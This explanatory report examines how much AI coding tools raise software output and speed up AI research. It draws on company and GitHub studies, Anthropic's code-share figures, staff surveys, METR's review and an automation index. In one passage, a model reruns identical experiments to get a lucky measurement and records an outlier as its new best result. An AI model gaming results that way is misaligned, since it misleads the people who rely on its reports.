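*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured success by the number of pull requests merged into the main code per engineer per month. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code without capping anyone's use.

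The baseline is the average from January to April 2025, before the announcement, when each active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they opened 44.3 each, 2.09 times as many. Output grew 2.3 times among the 246 developers who were active throughout the study, so new hires don't explain the rise. But some developers already used Cursor in early 2025, so the baseline includes some AI use. The ratio covers growth in output since then from all causes.

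To isolate the part due to AI, He and colleagues used a regression that in outline looks like this:

log(P) = developer + month + β₁ × A + β₂ × log(1 + K) + error

P is the number of pull requests a developer has in a month, A is 1 if the developer uses an AI tool and 0 if not, and K is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. The developer term controls for lasting differences between people, and the month term for anything that affected the whole company at once. At the usage developers had reached by April 2026, A adds 0.11 to the logarithm and K adds 0.27. The estimated uplift is therefore e^0.38, or about 1.46, compared with the raw figure of 2.09.

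Even 1.46 may be too high. Developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so K may partly result from high output. Two stricter methods, which never use people who have already adopted AI as the comparison group, put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

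The estimate may also be too low because some developers in the comparison group used AI. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the logs of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 had at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. The regression counts any gains they got from AI as part of the general trend.

### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

The data show little sign that engineers split their work into smaller pull requests to raise their counts, as they could if they knew their company was tracking them. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the estimated gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was.

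He and colleagues found that merge rates stayed about flat and that the share of changes later undone did not rise. These results are not reassuring, because people checked the code less carefully than before. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

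With less scrutiny, fewer bad changes may be rejected or noticed, so the rates could stay steady even if the code got somewhat worse. Steady rates are still evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers who opened AI-made pull requests also did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the following two weeks.

He et al. call their result an "upper envelope" because conditions at this company were unusually good. It was young and keen on AI, put no limit on spending, and had a public target. By April 2026, it was spending $856 per active developer per month on Claude Code. Even there, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Most companies with the same tools would probably gain less, although later models could produce larger gains.

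### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, supervised agents that edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a finished pull request. The study combines public GitHub activity with confidential Microsoft records of who used GitHub Copilot. It identifies the use of other tools from traces they leave in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads.

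Each adopter is matched with a developer who was about equally active in the same week one year earlier. Demirer and colleagues avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users may use AI privately. The match also had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding day, since people often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. The effect is then

effect = (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's output ÷ match's earlier average)

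If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 and their match goes from 5 to 6, the effect is 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3, or 130%. The main estimates use weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial enthusiasm has worn off.

As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23%. Supervised agents had an effect of 109%, which is too large to be just a burst of activity. Still, the method compares adopters with matches from the year before, so it would also attribute to AI any other change that made programmers more active during the adopters' year.

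| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates, mostly for different groups of people. The 180% for commits is 36% from people who started using autocomplete in 2022, plus 109% from supervised agents and 34% from autonomous ones in 2025. The 30% for releases, which are packaged versions of a program, leaves out autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves. It also covers tools with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly at all among adopters of OpenAI's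 Codex.

These averages give an occasional hobbyist the same weight as a full-time professional. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made fewer than one commit a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had made about 21 a week.

The two studies also disagree about why gains grow over time. The study by He and colleagues mainly finds that developers gain more as they use AI more, but it could not separate this from the effect of new models. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off for months, then jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such growth. This suggests that better models are the main cause, though a single jump is weak evidence. If they are, estimates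 of uplift go out of date with each new generation of models.

An earlier platform study found a much smaller effect. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million GitHub commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the summary published with its data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this raised output by only 3.6%, so AI can evidently write a large share of code without raising output much.

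### From shipped software to used software

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores, because more releases don't necessarily mean more software that people use. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps in Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline.

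Total use of new apps did not rise as more were released. The study measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in all three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users and don't serve niche tastes better. The second conclusion is somewhat too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have reached ten ratings.

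### Where the gain is lost

The study's explanation for the shrinking gains resembles Amdahl's law applied several times in a row. At each stage, people have to turn the output of the stage before into something larger, for example by reviewing several commits and combining them into a pull request. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces G times as much:

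G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output. As in Kwa's formula, σ measures substitution, in this case how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files. Applying it again gives 1.30 times as many commits, and three more steps give 1.09 times as many releases, close to the 1.10 in the data. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

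The formula assumes that people don't use the time they save to work on later stages. It also underestimates what agents achieve, because agents help with commits and pull requests as well as with writing code. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools improve. A good fit doesn't identify the bottleneck, because review, testing and decisions about what to build would all produce the same curve.

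The evidence that review is a bottleneck comes from the company study. After adjusting for size, the company's AI-made pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Waiting times for the slowest pull requests grew through 2025 and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped thorough human review. The company deploys every pull request automatically, so there was little left to slow the code down after review.

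On GitHub, some of the loss between pull requests and releases may come from how releases are counted. If a team that publishes one version a month puts twice as many improvements into each version, the count stays the same, so the 30% could understate how much more software people ship. Product decisions may also hold releases back, but neither study observes them directly.

Demand matters most at the last step. People have limited time for new apps and may take longer than three months to discover good ones. Use could also be flat because the additional apps are poor or unfinished. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

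### How far this applies to AI research

Weak demand is largely irrelevant to AI research because AI companies use their research code themselves. The flat download figures are therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up model development.

Other differences could make the gains in AI research either larger or smaller than these studies found. Much research code is new, and the company study found the largest gains in new code. But professional researchers and engineers probably resemble GitHub's most active users, who gained least in percentage terms. The GitHub data also exclude internal software, which is most of what AI companies write. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields.

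The general pattern probably carries over to AI research, with computing power and the choice of experiments among the bottlenecks. Skimping on review may also be riskier than in ordinary software, because a bug in an experiment may only change a number that everyone then believes, without the crash or complaint that often reveals a bug in an app. Measuring how much of the increase in code fails to become progress at an AI company would require counting completed experiments and the findings that end up in the next model, which neither study's data include.

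## Code counts and staff surveys at AI companies

AI companies rarely publish how many experiments they complete, but Anthropic and Google have published how much of their code AI writes, and Anthropic has asked its staff how much more they produce with AI. These figures cover people who build the most advanced models, whom METR's trials and the GitHub data mostly leave out. But outsiders can't check most of the figures, and taken literally, they exaggerate the effect on research. Eight times as much code per engineer at Anthropic, for example, may mean that AI progress there is only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

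### The share of code that AI writes

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Google has announced a similar rise, from 25% of new code to 50% and then 75%. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the 25% figure in October 2024, referring to code that AI generates and engineers then review and accept.

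The two companies' percentages are hard to compare because "written by AI" has no standard meaning. It can describe an engineer accepting a suggestion for the second half of a line or an agent writing a whole program overnight, and it may or may not include throwaway scripts. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into production code that its records can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the higher number in its headline and both in the text. The broader definition may suit AI research better, since researchers write many short-lived scripts, but the 90% is only an estimate.

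Even for production code, 80% is probably too low an estimate of Claude's share. Anthropic now merges about eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024 (8 × 0.2). That is hard to believe when one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the other 20% includes files that other software generates.

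The share of code that AI writes does not measure time saved. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 20 and AI writes 80, the AI share is 80% and the total is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 and AI adds 400, the share is also 80%, but the total is five times as large. In both cases, the time saved depends on how long the engineer spends instructing the AI and checking its work. The gain in research depends on whether a shortage of code was holding it back. Daniotti and colleagues' estimates for GitHub suggest that AI can write a large share of code while raising output very little.

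The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small, but it means the share written by people falls from 10% to 1%.

### Eight times as much code

Code per engineer comes closer to measuring output. According to Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Elsewhere in the same piece, Anthropic compares with 2021–2025 instead. Output was already rising in 2025, so that baseline would make the increase since 2024 somewhat larger.

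Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but the figure is the average amount of code per contributor. A few people running many agents could raise it a lot even if the median engineer gained much less. A contributor is anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so the figure also includes people who work on products, and possibly sales staff who have taken up coding.

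Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for lines of code and that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. Some of the additional work would never have been done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. That is an enormous speedup on the task, but it didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on the fixes.

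### From code to research

Kwa has made the most careful attempt to work out what eight times as much code means for research. His basic calculation rests on five assumptions:

- A new line of code is worth as much as an old one.
- Researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI.
- AI doesn't help with anything except code.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done.
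- Code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree (σ = 1 in his formula).

Under the last two assumptions, researchers keep spending half their time on code, so all the extra code comes from coding eight times faster. Their other work stays the same. Research output then grows by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83.

The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which already reflects how they shifted their time:

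| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17%, which frees a lot of time for other work, but they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute (σ = 3), they spend nearly all their time coding and need to code only 4.2 times as fast. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck, because the uplift in Kwa's formula depends least on σ when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

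The result depends far more on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30%, exactly 2 if it was one third, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine coding much more than critical coding, where mistakes are more serious. In one version, researchers had split their coding time equally between the two, and AI makes routine coding 22.6 times faster but critical coding only 2.8 times faster. Much of the additional code is then routine and less valuable, so the uplift falls to about 2.5. Other plausible splits give between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. AI could also help with reading, planning and writing. If it made that work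 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### What the extra lines are worth

The weakest assumption is that a new line is worth as much as an old one. AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and by Kwa's rough estimate they added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models were much older than those Anthropic now uses. If Anthropic's code were inflated by the same factor, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold.

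Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from terse human code to wordy AI code can't account for most of the later growth. But he concedes that code may get longer once people don't have time to read it.

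Readers of Kwa's calculation proposed having an AI delete every unnecessary line from large samples of human-written and AI-written code, without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much it removes from each. Anthropic could run this test on its own code.

Some of the code may work well and still contribute little to research. Kwa has seen a colleague's project in which the entire statistical analysis was redone for a single sanity check. He argues that such work can't be worthless if people choose their tasks sensibly. Someone who takes on a task because AI makes it 25 times faster must think it worth at least 1/25 as much, per hour it would take by hand, as the code they would otherwise write. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, a reader made a related point about the code that Anthropic's developers commit. Developers answer for what they submit, so many nearly worthless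 commits would imply that standards had fallen a long way.

However, people may not choose their tasks sensibly. Coding with agents can be more fun than thinking about a confusing result, and colleagues and managers can easily see the number of lines, even if nobody is paid for it. One commenter on the calculation thought most of Anthropic's new code was for products such as Claude Code. That code can win customers without speeding up research, so a company could allocate its time sensibly and still get much less research out of the extra code than Kwa infers. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, found that ideas now limited his team, which could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

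Nate Rush of METR finds a doubling of researcher output plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after correcting for that has very little value, the eightfold increase falls to about 2.7-fold. The table below applies Kwa's basic formula to these cases and then Redwood Research's conversion from labour to progress.

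| Case | Comparable code | Research uplift per person | Pace of research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Every line counts, but coding took only a third of the time | 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rush's example | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

All four rows start from the same count of merged lines. The count therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but choosing between 1.2 and 1.5 requires facts about the company's code and working time that Anthropic has not published.

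### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic also tested how well its models decide what to try next in research. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

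These percentages do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic chose moments where it already knew the researcher's decision could have been better, so many alternatives would have looked good. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If strong and weak moves were equally common, a model that won 64% of one set and 20% of the other would win about 42% overall. Nobody has published how common they are, and many ordinary decisions probably belong to neither set.

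The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the judge was itself a version of Claude.

### What staff report

A survey can cover everything a researcher does, including planning and discussion that don't show up in the code. In one early study, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, recruited through internal channels and direct contact. The study found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances that people said they would normally put off, and this kind of work raises output more than it saves time.

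Later surveys appeared in system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. The card for Opus 4.5 gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that 16 employees estimated the model made them 1.3 to 8 times as productive, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much.

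The wording of the March poll is better than a plain question about speed because it is meant to exclude work that people took on only because AI made it easy. But respondents still had to imagine a working day without AI, which many of them had not experienced for a long time. Anthropic expects the true uplift to have been somewhat lower than fourfold, since respondents may not have thought through the definition, and the developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

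We can't attribute the increase from two to four within a few weeks to the newer model alone, because the surveys had very different samples. Enthusiasm may also have contributed. People who have just received a new model are likely to think of the tasks it has made much faster before they notice which tasks now take most of their time.

### From personal output to company progress

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also gives an average uplift of about four. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, so that a few very large answers count for less. If one person reports twice the output and another reports eight times, the arithmetic mean is five and the geometric mean is four. But no average of individual gains measures how much the whole company speeds up. If a project needs equal contributions from both people, it may still finish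 only twice as fast, because the faster person has to wait for the slower one.

Anthropic concludes that a fourfold uplift makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and estimates that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40. Redwood Research disputes this and thinks about 5.3 would be enough, if "uplift" means that everyone does everything faster. If progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, whereas Redwood Research's formula gives 1.75. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it expects AI labour to matter less than Redwood Research does or doesn't take the survey answers at face value.

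Redwood Research suspects that the answers are too high. For Mythos Preview, it guesses with low confidence that AI was worth as much as having everyone at Anthropic work 1.55 times as fast. It believes well-informed employees would also choose a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Also that February, the median employee surveyed about Opus 4.6 reported a doubling. Both could be true, since the survey answer concerns a person's output and Amodei's figure seems to concern the company as a whole. Quoting a staff survey as a measure of the pace of AI progress can therefore be misleading.

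### METR's review of the February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used its survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on the survey because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests. If Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of modest improvements to its tools, it presumably couldn't automate research in any other field.

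In its May 2026 review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample of 16 respondents, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no".

METR also argued that a model might greatly speed up AI research long before it could replace a researcher. Even in a large, careful survey, a unanimous "no" to the question about replacement would therefore not rule out a dangerous acceleration.

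METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field since its release. Without that additional evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the report. It recommended larger samples, finer answer options and better framing, as well as other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning.

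Two months later, Anthropic surveyed only 18 people about the strengths and limits of Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it would have an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, one "yes" would be consistent with between almost none and about 27% of all staff thinking the model could already do this. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Such conversations can clear up a misunderstood question, but they can also nudge people towards the answer their employer expects.

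### What insiders can see

Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on that survey, when it decided that Mythos Preview couldn't replace its researchers. The officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, had talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic says the basis for this judgement is "inherently difficult" to make clear to others, because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

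Its examples make the argument more convincing. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial with four factual errors, and the user kept finding mistakes after asking twice for a fact check. In another, it finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result. Counting completed experiments would have made this session look very productive, but a colleague reading the notes would have seen that most of the work was useless.

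Insiders can also find out who deserves credit for a result. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Few outsiders could have established this. The episode is also a reason to distrust quick impressions, including survey answers collected soon after a model arrives.

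Insiders also have a stake in the results. A company that sells AI benefits if people believe its models make them far more productive. But under Anthropic's safety policy, it is a warning sign if AI doubles the pace of progress, which gives the company a reason to find a small effect on progress. Finding that AI makes individuals much more productive but speeds up progress only a little would suit both interests. That finding may also be true, since scarce computing power limits how much individual productivity speeds up progress.

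Outside reviewers with access to confidential material can check some of this, as METR did for the February report. Redwood Research would also like an independent organisation to interview staff and managers at several AI companies, using the same definitions at each. It would rather hear from employees who understand those definitions and follow AI forecasting than from a representative sample. That should reduce confusion about the question, but it introduces a selection effect, because people interested in forecasting AI may see its progress differently from their colleagues. The interviews could also cover how people divide their working time, which METR asked about in its survey of technical workers. The answers would help replace Kwa's guess that coding took up half of working time.

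## The share of research work done by AI

Staff surveys ask people to sum up everything AI does for them in one number, so the answers don't show which tasks AI does almost entirely and which it hardly helps with. Another approach is to list the tasks that make up AI research and rate AI's role in each. Anthropic did this and reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This automation share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, and it depends on how Anthropic listed, weighted and rated the tasks.

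### A task list for AI research

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations in the United States. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

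Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much finer list for AI research alone. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with subcategories. The fourth category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs and evaluations, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

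Epoch AI used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how far current AI automates each task. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table applies these levels to an invented example, an engineer responsible for a large training run.

| Level | AI's role | Example: looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | The engineer watches the charts and fixes every problem by hand |
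| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or wording | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the model's errors, and the engineer does the rest |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | AI investigates a sudden jump in errors, and the engineer tells it what to test and chooses the fix |
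| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a general instruction, while a person supervises and approves | AI watches the run overnight, finds a fault and prepares a restart for the engineer to approve |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run by itself |

The levels rank how much control AI has over a task, not how much time it saves. An engineer may save ten hours on a long task at AL2 and ten minutes on a short one at AL4. The steps between levels are also unequal, so an average of the ratings would mean little.

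Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects to revise the list. The list also describes how people do research today, and AI systems may work differently. If they can exchange results directly, they may never need to write a memo with the main findings. They might even make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover.

### How Anthropic built its index

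Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI but drew up its own list of tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company built what it calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index:

1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and compiled about 15,000 model development tasks from them.
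2. It organised these tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific categories.
3. Claude researched how people and AI carry out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

The 378 categories are far more detailed than Epoch AI's list, but each still covers about 40 of the sampled tasks on average. If Anthropic gave each category a single level, the rating for a category like "monitoring training runs" would have to cover both small tests and the company's largest run.

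Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August, 26% of the work was at AL4, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3, where AI works under close human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. Epoch AI's wording is less strict and allows a little human involvement.

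The rise since February looks very steep partly because the headline figure counts only work that has reached AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised them all to that level together. If the remaining tasks are much harder to hand over, the figure could next rise only slightly even if the model improves a lot.

The two published figures are a poor basis for a forecast. The share would reach 100% about a year and a half after August if it kept growing by the same number of percentage points each month, but in less than three months if it kept growing by the same factor. Even at 100%, people would supervise every task. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* points out that Anthropic did not make clear in its announcement how close it thinks it is to recursive self-improvement, in which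 a model builds its successor on its own.

IT之家 describes the sampling and rating of tasks, but gives no weights and mentions no human raters who checked Claude's scores.

### One set of ratings, three shares

"26% of the work" could mean 26% of tasks, of working hours or of something else. For example, if AI leads two of a team's four tasks this month, it leads 50% of the tasks, but those two tasks may take more or less than half of the team's working hours.

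| Task | Level | Hours a person used to need | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in the data pipeline | AL4 | 6 | 10 |
| Build a web page that charts results | AL4 | 14 | 10 |
| Look after a large training run | AL3 | 20 | 800 |
| Find out which training method to scale up | AL2 | 60 | 180 |

AI leads two of the four tasks. Together, those two tasks used to take 20 of 100 human hours, and they use 20 of 1,000 chip-hours. The right-hand column below shows what happens if AI also leads the training run.

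| Weighting | Share led by AI now | Share if AI also leads the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50% | 75% |
| Former human hours | 20% | 40% |
| Computing power | 2% | 82% |

AI's share depends on how finely the team divides the work into tasks. If the team listed the bug fix as three tasks (finding the bug, repairing it and testing the repair), AI would lead four of six tasks, and its share would rise from 50% to 67% without any change in the work.

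The hours people spent on each task before AI are the best of the three for estimating time saved, because Amdahl's law uses the fraction of working time that AI speeds up. But somebody has to estimate those hours, and tasks that nobody did before AI have none. Computing power shows who runs the compute-heavy experiments, but it gives almost no weight to decisions that use little compute, such as choosing a research question that determines what everyone else does for months.

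Weighting by current working hours would give another answer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Agents therefore accounted for about 86% of the combined hours, while Claude led 26% of AI R&D work that month. The two figures cover different work, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

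For questions about safety, it might make sense to weight tasks by how much harm a mistake could do. The decision to launch a training run would then get a large weight, even though it takes few hours.

### Why the share can rise without faster research

A team completes 100 tasks a month, and AI leads one of them. Six months later, the team still does the same 100 tasks at the same speed, but agents also do 34 small new ones, such as additional charts and sanity checks. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, so its share has risen from 1% to 26% even though the original research is no faster.

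New tasks that only AI made worthwhile could well have contributed to the rise at Anthropic, though there is no evidence that they explain all of it. The company's list comes from July 2026, when people had already taken on such tasks. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the chart of the index starts in August 2025. If Anthropic applied the July list to those earlier months, it rated AI's role in some tasks that hardly anyone was doing at the time. A list from August 2025 would leave out most of this new work and might show a slower rise.

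Weighting work by the hours a person would need can make the problem worse. For example, the 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 would count as four years of human work.

Even for a fixed set of tasks, the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that the 26% is a share of the hours humans used to spend, that work at AL4 no longer takes any human time, and that everything else takes as long as before. Amdahl's law then gives an overall speedup of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. If labour and computing power contribute equally to research output, output rises by only 16%.

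AI presumably also speeds up work at AL3, and that speedup may matter more because so much of the work is at AL3. Suppose 26% of former hours are at AL4 and go five times as fast, 64% are at AL3, and the remaining 10% are unchanged. If AI makes the AL3 work 1.2 times as fast, people are about 1.5 times as fast overall. If it makes the AL3 work twice as fast, they are about 2.1 times as fast. The automation shares are the same in both cases, so the index is too.

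People also have to check what AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at the company as Claude wrote more code. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring what they do, which the study calls "meta-work". Meta-work takes up time that AI has saved elsewhere, but it could even raise the automation share if agents do some of it.

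The share of work at AL4 grew more than 26-fold between February and August, but the measured pace of progress has changed much less. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### Following the money and the hours

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. They believed that no single metric would track automation perfectly, but that several could make up for each other's weaknesses. The metrics include experiments, surveys, records of daily work and company-wide figures. Two of them could help show whether a rising automation share reflects a real change in how research gets done.

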